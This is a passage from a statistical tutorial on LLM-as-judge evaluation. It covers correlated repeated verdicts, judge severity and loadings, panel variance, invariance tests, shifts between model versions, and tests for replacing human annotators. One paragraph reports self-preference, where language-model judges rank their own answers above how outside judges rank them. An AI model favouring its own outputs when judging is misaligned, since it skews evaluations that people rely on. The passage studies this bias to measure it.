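k ~ (1 − θ) BetaBin(N, ε₀s, (1 − ε₀)s) + θ BetaBin(N, (1 − ε₁)s, ε₁s), with s = (1 − ρ)/ρ

The new parameter ρ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same transcript, among transcripts with the same D. The model reduces to the binomial one if ρ is 0, and the judge always repeats its first verdict on a transcript if ρ is 1.

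The model assumes that the calls are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the same verdicts is equally probable, so the count contains all the information. This is reasonable when every call uses the same AI model, prompt and settings and has no access to earlier answers. The assumption would fail if the provider updated the AI model halfway through. The statistical model also uses a single ρ for both categories. Zhang and Martinez collected ten ratings for every item and note that testing exchangeability directly would require varying the number of ratings.

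N calls contain as much information as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, which can never exceed 1/ρ. The same formula applies to the marks in the numerical example, where the observer factor makes up 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6 of the variance that does not come from the trait. Ten marks from one judge therefore contain as much information as 10 / 6.4 = 1.6 marks from different judges, and the limit is 1.7 however many marks the judge gives.

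To measure ρ, Zhang and Martinez collected 52,500 verdicts from seven open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The models judged answers to reasoning questions, not conversations. They decided whether each answer was correct, usually by comparing it with a reference answer, and human labels served as the ground truth. On the part of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten calls were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Larger models did not have noticeably lower correlations. The models' own ratings of an item's difficulty explained at most 35% of the excess variation, and usually much less.

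Ignoring the correlation makes the results look too precise. At the median correlation, a standard error that treats ten calls as independent is about 2.7 times too small. Ignoring it also biases the error rates, because mistakes the judge repeats on every call are counted as correct verdicts. This is the worse problem, since more calls do not reduce the bias. Suppose the judge's false acceptance rate is 0.15 and it answers yes ten times out of ten on a harmless transcript. The binomial model gives this a probability of 0.15¹⁰, about 6 in a billion, so the analysis will classify the transcript as containing false reassurance and count all ten answers as correct. With ρ = 0.75, the beta-binomial model gives the same event a probability of 7%.

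The benchmark results show the same pattern. The binomial model underestimated the total error rate, ε₀ + ε₁, in all 42 of Zhang and Martinez's combinations of model, prompt and benchmark part, by a median of 0.31. Its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate never contained the rate calculated from human labels. On the balanced part, the beta-binomial intervals contained that rate about 90% of the time. They were about twelve times as wide as the binomial intervals, which is roughly the width the data justify.

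A majority vote over repeated calls doesn't avoid the problem. In simulations with independent verdicts, the majority of ten calls classified 99.6% of items correctly, compared with 86% for a single call. With ρ = 0.90, both were about 86%.

The beta-binomial model is only a partial remedy when the correlation is high. In simulations with a true total error rate of 0.25, it underestimated the rate by only 0.02 at ρ = 0.50, but by 0.10 at 0.75 and by 0.19 at 0.90, almost as much as the binomial model did. High correlations are the usual case, since most of the seven judges had correlations above 0.7 with the benchmark's standard prompt. When nearly all counts are 0 or 10, the analyst can hardly tell an accurate judge from one that just repeats its first verdict on each item. At ρ = 1 the two are indistinguishable, so the method cannot be used for a judge at temperature 0 that always repeats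 itself. Even at lower correlations, the analyst generally needs at least five verdicts per item to estimate ρ along with the error rates.

Fitting the model without labels also requires assuming that the judge says yes more often when D = 1 than when D = 0. This assumption was false for all seven judges on the harder part of the benchmark when they did not see the reference answer. The fitted model then tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. Even when the assumption held, individual classifications were unreliable if the two rates differed by less than 0.2.

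A few labels can correct the estimated prevalence. In three combinations where the difference was about 0.16, revealing the truth for 5% of the items reduced the average error from 0.29 to 0.03. A simple random sample would have reduced it somewhat less, because Zhang and Martinez chose the labelled items to match the true proportions of right and wrong answers. The labels did not improve the ranking of individual items. If the company wants to know what share of its transcripts contain false reassurance, it should pay the auditor to label some of them before it pays for more calls, but it needs a better judge to identify which transcripts contain it.

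## When the same named judges score everything

Few evaluations of AI systems draw new judges for each item. More often, researchers choose a few language models by name and have each one score every item. Suppose the support company does this with five judges and all 1,000 transcripts. The data look the same as before, with one column per judge, but the third column now always contains the same judge's scores. That judge can have its own severity, which the analyst can estimate.

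### Fixed and random effects

With one mark per judge and transcript, Meiser and Steinwascher's model for crossed designs applies, with γ for the rater effect:

Y_tr = T_t + γ_r + E_tr

Here γ is the offset of judge r, which is positive for a lenient judge and negative for a severe one. In the model for random draws, γ was a loading. An analyst can treat the five offsets as fixed effects, which are unknown constants, or as random effects, which are draws from a distribution whose variance the analyst estimates.

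Statisticians use "fixed" and "random" inconsistently. Gelman (2005), in *Analysis of variance*, lists five definitions and points out that the same effects can be fixed under one and random under another. The definition that suits judges well calls effects fixed if they are interesting in themselves and random if the interest is in the underlying population. Gelman also suggests asking how the conclusions change when a set of effects is treated as random instead of fixed, using the same data.

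When judges have scored everything, their estimated offsets are almost the same whether the model treats them as fixed or random. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) sets out both versions for simulated marks from human and automated graders. In the random version, a grader's estimate moves towards the average of its group, and moves further when the grader has given few marks. If the offsets have a variance of 0.6 and the remaining variance is 1.1, an offset estimated from five marks keeps 73% of its distance from the group average, and one from 1,000 marks keeps 99.8%. The choice between fixed and random offsets has a much larger effect on the uncertainty of the panel's average.

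### The variance of a panel's average

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five language models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench, and the same five models judged all the answers on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers fitted a separate statistical model for each model they evaluated. The score that judge r gives to answer j on question i is

X_ijr = μ + α_i + β_ij + γ_r + ε_ijr

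The constant μ is the average score the full panel would give, α depends on the question, β on the particular answer, and ε is the remainder. The offsets γ are deviations from the panel's average, so they sum to zero.

If we average the scores over n questions, m answers to each question, and K judges drawn from the K_tot judges in the panel, the first two variances shrink to σ²_α/n and σ²_β/(nm), and the remainder to σ²_ε/(nmK). Adding questions does not reduce the variance from the judges' offsets, because the same K judges score every question.

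The judges' part follows from how the draws depend on each other. One draw has variance σ²_γ. If the first judge has offset γ, the other offsets in the panel sum to −γ, so the second draw averages −γ/(K_tot − 1). The covariance of two draws is therefore −σ²_γ/(K_tot − 1). The variance of the mean is the sum of K variances and K(K − 1) covariances, divided by K²:

[Kσ²_γ − K(K − 1)σ²_γ/(K_tot − 1)] / K² = σ²_γ/K × (K_tot − K)/(K_tot − 1)

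The whole formula is

Var(mean) = σ²_α/n + σ²_β/(nm) + σ²_ε/(nmK) + σ²_γ/K × (K_tot − K)/(K_tot − 1)

When Llama 3.3 70B was the model under evaluation, σ²_γ was 0.503. With five judges in the panel, the last term takes these values:

| Judges used | Variance from judge offsets | Standard deviation in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.503 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.189 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.084 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.031 | 0.18 |
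| 5 | 0 | 0 |

With one judge and one answer per question, the other three terms add up to 0.028, so the choice of judge accounts for about 95% of the variance.

### Five judges as a sample

The zero in the last row is correct if the question is what these five judges think of Llama on average. If they are a sample from a large pool and the question is what the pool thinks, the uncertainty is not zero, because the variance of their average is the pool's variance divided by five.

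The figure of 0.503 is too low as an estimate of the pool's variance. *CyclicJudge* calculates it in the appendix by dividing the sum of the squared offsets by five and subtracting a small correction for noise. Dividing by five is right for a complete panel. For a sample, the divisor should be four, because the offsets are measured from the sample's own average, which lies closer to the five judges than the pool's average does. The published scores confirm that the divisor was five. The judges gave Llama 7.87, 8.71, 6.90, 8.58 and 7.26, and the squared deviations from the mean sum to 2.52. Dividing by five gives 0.504, close to the reported 0.503, while dividing by four gives 0.631.

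The estimate for a wider pool is therefore 0.503 × 5/4 = 0.629, and the variance of the five-judge average is 0.629/5 = 0.126. The standard error is 0.35 points, whereas the fixed-panel formula gives zero.

Even this figure is rough, because the variance of a wider population is inherently difficult to estimate from only five levels, as Gelman notes in *Rejoinder to "Analysis of variance"*. If the offsets are roughly normal, a 95% interval for the pool's variance runs from 0.23 to 5.2. The five judges also weren't drawn at random, though treating them as a sample is still partly defensible. *Discussion of "Analysis of variance"* gives the example of the 50 US states, which economists often regard as part of a larger hypothetical population when they are looking for a general law. A company that announces how "AI judges" rate its assistant is likewise making a general claim, so a standard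 error of zero would be misleading. But the figure of 0.35 depends on the assumption that the five judges resemble random draws.

### Judges that take turns

Scoring an answer with the full panel takes five calls. CyclicJudge uses fewer by having the judges take turns, so that each scores an equal share of the answers and the offsets cancel in the average. The table compares four ways to use five calls per question. The variances are for Llama and leave out differences between questions, which are the same in every row. The last column gives the share of 5,000 subsamples in which the model ranked first, of the five evaluated, was not the one the full panel ranked first.

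| Use of five calls per question | Variance of Llama's average | Different top model |
|---|---|---|
| One judge scores five answers | 0.506 | 51.3% |
| A randomly chosen judge for each of five answers | 0.0047 | 32.8% |
| All five judges score one answer | 0.0058 | 27.2% |
| Judges take turns over five answers | 0.0034 | 20.0% |

With ten times the budget, the last figure fell to 0.2%, while the single judge still picked a different winner about half the time. Some of these changes matter little, because the panel's two best models averaged 8.75 and 8.72. On MindEval, a benchmark of mental-health support where the best model led by half a point, using a single judge changed the winner in 20% of subsamples, and the other three schemes never changed it.

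The support company already has its transcripts, so it could give each of the five judges a different 200 and pay for 1,000 calls instead of 5,000. It should shuffle the transcripts first, or one judge might get most of the refund cases. The judges' offsets would then cancel out in the overall average but still affect individual marks, so a transcript that went to the most severe judge would look worse than it is. To compare single transcripts, the company has to estimate each judge's offset and subtract it.

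### Subtracting a judge's severity

Estimating the judges' offsets requires them to score some of the same items. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, warn that the data become weakly linked if one group of raters scores items that nobody else scores. A low average from that group could then mean either that the raters are severe or that the items are poor. The company could have all five judges score a shared set of perhaps 100 transcripts and use those scores to estimate the offsets.

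*GIM* applies this correction on a large scale. Its five judges scored answers to 820 problems from 53 configurations, nearly all of them a language model at a particular setting for how long it reasons. The analysts used item response theory, a family of models that separates the ability of whoever answers from the properties of each question. They converted every score, which lies between 0 and 1, to log-odds y and fitted

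y_ijk = a_j(θ_i − b_j) + γ_k + ε_ijk

θ_i is the ability of configuration i, b_j is the difficulty of problem j, and a_j is the problem's discrimination, which works like a loading. The offsets γ_k of the five judges sum to zero. They ranged from +0.560 for Gemini 3 Flash to −0.541 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Take an answer for which a judge with no offset would be expected to give log-odds of 1, or a score of 0.73. Gemini 3 Flash would give it about 0.83 and Claude 4.5 Haiku about 0.61.

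The offset is outside the bracket because a lenient judge reads the answer more generously but does not make the problem easier. The many-facet Rasch model, the usual model for rater severity, instead subtracts severity from ability, as it does difficulty. With the offset outside, the gap of 1.10 logits between the most lenient and most severe judges is on the scale of the scores, not the abilities. *GIM* therefore overstates the effect when it calls the gap a third of the range of abilities. Without the correction, the most lenient judge raised ability estimates by 0.36 logits on average and the most severe lowered them by 0.35, a combined difference of about a fifth of that range.

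With the correction, any one of the five judges recovered the abilities from the joint analysis with an average error of 0.10 to 0.16 logits, and no configuration moved by more than three places. This is a slightly easier test than placing a new model, because the joint analysis had used the same judges' scores. The correlations of at least 0.998 between single-judge and joint abilities show that these judges ranked the configurations almost identically, which is why one number per judge was enough. They aren't further evidence that the correction works, because subtracting a constant doesn't affect a correlation.

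The correction covers only the five judges that took part in the calibration, a limit that *GIM* calls a "hard boundary". To add a sixth, the analysts would have to rescore the problems with it and refit the model. The zero point, which is the average of the judges in the panel, would also move. If the sixth judge were 0.6 logits more lenient than the average of the first five, the new average would be 0.1 higher and every existing offset would fall by 0.1. *GIM* has no human scores that could show whether the panel's average is too generous.

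### Judges that favour particular models

When the same judges score every system, their general severity cancels out of the comparison. Correcting for it matters when different judges score different systems or when a score has to clear a fixed threshold. The changes of winner in *CyclicJudge* come from judges that are lenient towards some models and not others, rather than from general severity. Zhu and colleagues fitted each evaluated model separately, so their offsets combine a judge's general severity with its particular leniency or harshness towards that model.

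On MindEval's scale from 1 to 5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge scored the five models 0.39 points below the panel on average. A single correction for this judge would add 0.39 to all its scores.

| Evaluated model | Panel | Claude as judge | Difference | Difference after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.43 | 4.84 | +0.41 | +0.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.93 | 3.39 | −0.54 | −0.15 |
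| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.85 | 3.31 | −0.54 | −0.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.40 | 2.85 | −0.55 | −0.16 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.48 | 1.74 | −0.74 | −0.35 |

The correction brings the judge closer to the panel on four models and nearly doubles its advantage for its own answers. A judge with a higher loading would also score the best model too high and the worst too low, but that doesn't seem to be the reason here. A straight line through the other four models predicts a score of about 4.0 for Claude's answers, well short of 4.84. For Gemini as judge, the same calculation predicts 4.75 for Claude's answers, and the actual score was 4.72, so a higher loading may be all that sets Gemini apart. Four points are few for such a line, but the two cases need different remedies. A loading of its own would take care of Gemini, while Claude needs a term for the particular pair of judge and model:

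score = system + judge + (system × judge) + error

Dubois and colleagues estimate a separate parameter for each such pair. This takes no extra data when a fixed panel scores everything, but it is harder when the data are thin. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish analysed 15 human raters' scores for news summaries from 19 systems, and found that a rater's severity varied from system to system. They could not estimate a single model for all the systems, so they fitted one per system. After their correction, two systems trained on human feedback ranked above the one with the highest raw average. Most raters had scored all 19 summaries of any article they saw, so severity that was constant across systems should have largely cancelled out. The new order probably comes from something else, such as differences in how raters used the scale, which the correction also covers, or the lack of a common zero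 point across the separate fits.

Severity can also depend on the question or the material. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) compared nine language models with human raters on ten questions about hate speech. The models needed much stronger evidence than humans did before agreeing that a comment was dehumanising or called for violence or genocide. The milder questions were spaced about as they were for humans. In *CyclicJudge*, Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench and one of the harshest on MindEval. The company should not assume that offsets estimated on refund conversations will hold for medical ones.

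The best-known interaction is self-preference, in which a judge favours its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight language models ranked answers to medical questions, and each placed its own answer higher than outside judges did. The effect persisted after the researchers accounted for how generously each judge scored. But self-preference may be a small part of the problem. In Anand's data, it explained only 0.8 to 4.8% of the variance from interactions between systems and judges, so excluding judges from the assistant's own model family would leave most of that variance in place.

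Anand treats judges as random, so this variance is divided by the number of judges and never reaches zero. With one judge, even unlimited questions would not make a difference between two systems detectable unless it was at least 1.96 × √(2σ²(system × judge)), which came to between 0.40 and 1.09 points on a scale from 0 to 5. The median improvement in 60 published comparisons was 0.28 points. If a fixed panel scores everything, the interactions are part of the panel's opinion and add no sampling error. That opinion may be no better than one judge's. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared judges with human votes on the same pairs of answers and found that a majority of five judges did no better than the best single judge.

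Changing the judges' task can help more than adding judges. When Anand's judges chose between a system's answer and a fixed baseline instead of giving a mark, the variance from interactions fell to about a hundredth of the variance between systems. The test covered only 11 systems, but the improvement was much larger than its uncertainty. However, the comparisons introduced a strong order effect, with a system winning 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. This advantage varied between systems, reaching 25 points for one, so a constant correction would fail here too. To find out which of two versions of its assistant gives less false reassurance, the company can have each judge compare the two versions' replies to the same customer messages, once in each order.

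## Testing whether language model judges are interchangeable

An analyst can learn from the sampling plan whether the company drew its judges at random, but needs data to test whether the judges are alike enough to replace one another. If five judges from the pool each score all 1,000 transcripts, the analyst can compare their averages, loadings and error variances, and the covariances between judges.

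A pool may contain both severe and lenient judges, so two judges can differ even if they were drawn at random. If the company draws new judges for every transcript, these differences become part of the observer factor, and the model for random draws still holds. The differences cause problems when the same few judges score everything, or when the company replaces one judge with another partway through the year.

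### Similar correlations with human scores

Researchers often validate a judge by correlating its scores with human ones. *LLM Judges as Raters*, from August 2026, shows how much this can miss. Twelve judges from four providers scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for a Brazilian national exam, and 11 of the judges also scored 1,400 English school essays. Every judge scored each of its essays three times.

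On the Portuguese essays, all 12 judges had correlations of 0.47 to 0.56 with the human scores, but their average severities differed by up to 219 points on a 0–1000 scale. The most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had correlations of 0.50 and 0.53. Amazon's Nova Lite scored the essays 148 points lower than the humans did. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays would have passed on their human score but failed on Nova Lite's.

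Correlations do not reflect differences in the judges' severity or in how much of the scale they use. Two judges with equal correlations can also disagree with each other. If both correlate with the human scores at r, their correlation with each other can lie anywhere between 2r² − 1 and 1. For r = 0.5 the range is −0.5 to 1, so the judges might share nearly all their errors, or one might err upwards wherever the other errs downwards.

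Judges that agree about equally well with the labels on one kind of material may also differ widely on another. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when two raters always agree. On MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences between chatbot answers, the judges' kappas ranged from 0.38 to 0.51. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, they ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B scored almost the same on MT-Bench, at 0.49 and 0.47, but 0.88 and 0.28 on JudgeBench.

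Noise in the human scores can also hide differences between judges, because it lowers every judge's correlation by the same factor and so pushes the correlations closer together. The Portuguese essays had only one pooled human score each, so this noise probably explains part of the narrow band.

### Average severity

The simplest test compares the judges' average marks on the same transcripts. If the gap between two judges' marks has a standard deviation of 1 point across 1,000 transcripts, the average gap has a standard error of 1/√1000, or about 0.03 points. An average gap of 0.07 points is then statistically significant, although it hardly matters. The company should decide in advance how large an average gap it can tolerate, say 0.3 points, and check whether the confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −0.3 and 0.3.

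The judges in the essay audit differed by far more than any such limit. On the English essays, their severity varied 8 to 15 times as much as the difference between two trained raters would imply.

If the judges fail only this test, the company can subtract each judge's severity. *LLM Judges as Raters* tried this using anchor essays, which already had human scores. The judges' root-mean-square error against the human scores was 191 points before correction. It fell to 167 with 10 anchor essays per judge and to 160 with 100. Most of the error remained because judges also disagreed about particular essays. These disagreements made up 14.3% of the total variance, almost as much as the 16.7% from severity. For Nova Lite, the correction reduced the share of essays that wrongly failed from 56% to 10%, but 16% then wrongly passed.

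The correction also depends on the rubric. When 11 of the judges gave Portuguese essays one overall score instead of five separate ones, their severities changed by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores. A company that rewrites its two questions should re-estimate the severities.

### Loadings

The many-facet Rasch model of rater severity assumes that all raters have equal loadings. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits it to ratings of summaries, separately for human and language model raters. The log-odds that rater r gives summary i category c + 1 rather than c on dimension d are

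θ_i − ρ_r − δ_d − τ_c

where θ is the quality of the summary, ρ the rater's severity, δ the difficulty of getting a high score on that dimension, and τ the difficulty of the step between the two categories. Severity is the only thing that can differ between raters, because θ has a coefficient of 1 for all of them.

Two judges can have the same average mark and still fail the test of equal loadings. Suppose judge A's expected mark is T and judge B's is 2.5 + 0.5T. If the transcripts average T = 5, both judges average 5. But for a transcript with T = 1, A's expected mark is 1 and B's is 3. If the company investigates every transcript with a mark below 2, it will miss some of the worst ones when it uses B. Adding a constant to B's marks can't make the judges agree on every transcript, because the gap between them changes with T.

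To test the loadings, the analyst fits the factor model twice, once with equal loadings and once with free ones, and checks whether the constraint worsens the fit by more than chance would. Geiser and colleagues use a chi-square difference test for this. They call equal loadings weak invariance. Adding equal intercepts gives strong invariance, and adding equal error variances gives strict invariance. They test the loadings first because if these differ, the gap between two judges depends on the transcript and there is no single severity to compare. The analyst should not interpret the judges' averages as severity until the loadings have passed this test, even though averages are easier to check.

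The essay audit contains some evidence of unequal loadings between judges and humans. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points above the human scores, and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Part of this pattern is an artefact, because an essay with a very low human score probably had some bad luck with its rater, so almost any second score will be higher. The English essays had two human raters, so a cleaner check was possible, which grouped essays by one rater's score and compared the judges with the other rater. The judges still compressed the scale on two of the four sets of essays, but the effect was absent on one of the remaining sets and reversed on the other.

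Researchers disagree about what to do with a judge whose loading differs from the others. As Sachdeva and Boudol explain, Rasch measurement requires the data to fit a fixed model, so the judge counts as faulty. A factor analyst would keep the judge and give it its own loading. This suits a company that has already paid for the marks, but judges with their own loadings are no longer interchangeable.

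### Error variances

Judges can give the same marks on average and respond equally to quality, but differ in how much their marks vary from one call to the next. To test for this, the analyst needs repeated marks from each judge on the same transcripts. In the essay audit, this variance differed by a factor of about six between judges.

A failure means that some judges give more precise marks than others. It is the least serious failure, because the company can call the noisier judges more often or give their marks less weight. Lowering the temperature may also remove it. The audit used a temperature of 0.7, which accounted for 38 to 100% of the variation between calls, depending on the judge. Setting the temperature to 0 changed average severity by at most 9 points out of 1000.

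Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the 16 judges that Norman and colleagues tested for this, and it also had the strongest tendency to favour an answer because of its position.

### Covariances between pairs of judges

If all judges have the same loading and their observer factors are unrelated, every pair of judges has the same covariance. In *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, Sunkavalli (2026), who also wrote the essay audit, tests this by dividing the standard deviation of the covariances by their mean. This dispersion test is a check before the paper's main task, which is to estimate how far an external set of scores shares the judges' errors.

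Suppose T has a variance of 4 and three judges have loadings of 1, 1 and 0.5. The covariance is 4 for the first two judges and 2 for each of the other pairs. The covariances have a mean of 2.67 and a standard deviation of 0.94, and dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives a statistic of 0.35. If the three loadings were equal, the statistic would be 0, apart from sampling error. To allow for that error, the analyst simulates many data sets with equal true covariances and sets the threshold at the value the statistic exceeds in only 5% of them.

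Sunkavalli applied the test to two real panels, and both failed:

| Panel | Material | Statistic | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three human raters | 431 stories, rated for coherence from 1 to 5 | 0.589 | 0.247 |
| Six language models from six providers | 499 right and wrong answers to maths and science questions | 0.175 | 0.064 |

The human raters used the scale very differently, with one giving 62% of the stories the top mark and another giving 41% the bottom mark. The simulations behind the threshold reproduced these habits, so the habits alone cannot explain the failure. For the language model judges, Sunkavalli knew which answers were correct and could measure how strongly each judge's score responded to correctness (its loading). The loadings ranged from 0.324 to 0.870, so a correct answer raised one judge's score 2.7 times as much as another's.

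Rescaling the judges by dividing each one's scores by its loading did not help. When Sunkavalli did this, the statistic rose from 0.175 to 0.343. The judges also differed in how strongly they reflected the errors they shared, and dividing by a small loading magnified those errors. A company that corrects the loadings should therefore repeat the dispersion test before it calls its judges interchangeable.

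Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. The table gives the probability that the test detects a second shared influence that affects some judges more than others. The spread measures how much that influence's effect varies across judges.

| Spread across judges | 500 items | 2,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 0.4 | 0.23 | 0.93 |
| 0.6 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

With 500 items, the test fails a panel with a spread of 0.2 no more often than a panel with no spread. Suppose a panel is equally likely to have a spread of 0.4 or none. With 500 items, the probability of a pass is 0.77 if the spread is 0.4 and 0.95 if there is none, so a pass raises the probability of no spread only from 50% to 55%. With 2,000 items, a pass would raise it to 93%.

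Sunkavalli had no real panel known to be adequate, so nobody has yet shown that the test would pass one. The test also does not measure the judges' severity or error variances, because covariances between judges depend on neither. Nor can it detect an error that all judges share equally, because such an error raises every covariance by the same amount.

### Similarity within a model family

Covariances between judges may be unequal because models from the same family can share training data and methods, which may lead them to make the same mistakes. Sunkavalli's family-block test subtracts the average covariance between judges of different families from the average covariance between judges of the same family. Under a model with equal loadings, the difference equals the variance of whatever the members of a family share beyond what all judges share.

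The test needs at least two families, one of them with at least two judges. In simulations with six judges in three families and 4,000 items, it detected family effects with standard deviations of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 in every run, and it gave a false positive in 4 of 100 runs with no family effect. Sunkavalli's panel of language models had only one judge per provider, so it could not be used to try the test on real judges. Anand's data, in which judges disagreed about twice as much across families as within them, suggest the effect exists outside simulations.

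Unequal loadings can be mistaken for a family effect. If one family's judges all use a wide range of marks, their covariances with each other will be large even if they share no errors specific to that family. The analyst should therefore test whether the loadings are equal before testing for a family effect.

A family effect can lower the reliability of averaged judgments. In the earlier example, the variance was 0.5 for the trait, 0.3 for the observer factor and 0.2 for error, and three judges with unrelated observer factors had a reliability of 0.75. If half of the observer variance, 0.15, is shared by judges from the same family, averaging three judges from one family does not reduce that part, and their reliability is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.15 + 0.35/3) = 0.65. Three judges from different families still have a reliability of 0.75.

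However, judges from the same model family can differ. Norman and colleagues measured how far each judge's choices departed from an even split between the first and second answer. The departure was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Judges from the same family therefore still need the tests of severity and loadings.

### New versions of a judge

A judge that passes today may fail after its provider updates the model. *LLM Judges as Raters* compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Portuguese essays:

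| Change of judge | Change in average score, out of 1000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance could explain. The two Claude Sonnet updates moved in opposite directions, so the company cannot predict the next shift from the last one. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years, its students would have seemed to get worse by 0.74 standard deviations without any change in their writing. All the judges ran on one hosting platform, whose software may have caused part of the shifts.

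In four of the five cases, the update changed the judge's agreement with humans as well as its severity, contrary to the audit's prediction that only severity would change. Tracking agreement might therefore reveal an update, but it would not show how large a correction is needed. Comparing the average scores that both versions give the same essays is a better check. With 20 essays, this detected four of the five shifts with a probability of at least 0.86. The smallest shift, 19 points, needed about 100 essays.

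If the two versions fail the test, the company should not mix their marks until it has corrected the new one. It should score the shared transcripts with both versions while both are available. One provider withdrew Claude Sonnet 4 from the audit between the Portuguese and English essays, and nobody there could have measured a shift from it after that.

### Letting a language model join human raters

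A company with a pool of human raters may want to know whether a language model can replace one of them, which is a different question from whether several models are interchangeable with one another. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose the alt-test for deciding whether a model can replace a human rater. It needs at least three human annotators who have all scored the same sample, usually of 50 to 100 items. For example, three crowd workers and a language model might each mark the same 100 transcripts.

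1. Leave out one worker. On each transcript, measure how close the model's mark is to the marks of the other two workers, and how close the left-out worker's mark is. If the other two gave 4 and 6, the model gave 5 and the left-out worker gave 8, the root-mean-square distances are 1 and 3.2, so the model is closer.
2. Calculate the share of transcripts on which the model is at least as close as the worker, and the share on which the worker is at least as close as the model. Ties count towards both.
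3. Test whether the model's share is significantly larger than the worker's share minus a margin ε. Calderon and colleagues set ε to 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, because replacing more expensive people saves more.
4. Repeat this for each worker, and correct the p-values for the number of tests.
5. The model passes if it beats at least half of the workers.

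If the model's share is 0.70 and the worker's is 0.65, the test compares 0.70 with 0.55. With 100 transcripts the p-value is 0.033, which is low enough for a single test. But if the other two workers gave the same result, the correction would require p-values of at most 0.027, and the model would not beat any of the three. With 200 transcripts and the same shares, the p-value falls to 0.005 and the model beats all three.

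The margin lets a model pass even if it is worse than the people it replaces. Against experts, a model with a share of 0.60 can beat an annotator with a share of 0.75, given enough items.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models, all now outdated, on ten data sets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. The results also depended on the question. In a data set about the emotional support that chatbots give to queer teenagers, every model passed on sensitivity, but every model failed on four of the other nine aspects. The support company should therefore test its two questions separately.

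### When different people score different items

The alt-test requires the same people to score the whole sample, which rarely happens on crowdsourcing platforms. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) presents a version that needs at least three human marks per item and does not use the annotators' names. This version measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance.

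The test draws a random sample of the items with replacement, and three human marks for each. It then makes a copy of this panel in which the language model's mark replaces one human mark on every item, and calculates alpha for both panels. After repeating this several hundred times, it checks whether

alpha(mixed) − alpha(human) + 0.1 × (1 − alpha(human))

is above zero in at least about 95% of the samples. The last term is the tolerated loss. If the humans' alpha is 0.60, the mixed panel's may fall by 0.04, and if it is 0.90, by only 0.01.

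In simulations where every annotator had a known error rate, a model that was more accurate than the humans passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200. Less accurate models passed less than 5% of the time. When the humans hardly agree, a model has little agreement to reduce, and the tolerated loss is large by comparison, so a model that answered at random sometimes passed when the humans' alpha was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only if alpha is at least 0.2.

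The test covered 18 models and 20 data sets of text, images, audio and video. With prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations. Using each model's best prompting method raised this to 95, but trying several methods also gives a model more chances to pass by luck. One image data set had independent correct labels. On that data set, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average human, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

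A model can pass the test for the whole pool of raters but fail it for some groups within the pool. On DICES-350, a set of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, four models passed overall. When Omar and colleagues ran the test within each of 13 demographic groups, only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx raters. This matters to the support company if, for example, older customers have a different idea of what counts as reassurance.

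### Observational equivalence

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, argue more broadly from text classification in political science. They took one yes-or-no question from each of 14 published studies, such as whether a text contains negative campaigning, and drew 100 texts for each question. Thirteen language models and the three authors, all doctoral students, labelled the texts with the same instructions. In a separate survey, 165 crowd workers labelled smaller samples.

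In the seven tasks where the humans agreed more, their average alpha with each other was 0.61. All models except the oldest, Mistral 7B, had alphas with the humans between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven tasks, the humans' alpha with each other was 0.28, and the same models' alphas with the humans were between 0.29 and 0.44. The crowd workers agreed less with the doctoral students than the recent models did.

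The models also had trouble with the same texts as the humans. In the first group of tasks, a model agreed with one human on 89% of the texts where the other two humans agreed, but on only 66% of those where they disagreed. For one task, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions. The humans' alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached 0.54 to 0.64. They conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and rules, and that a human label should not automatically override a model's.

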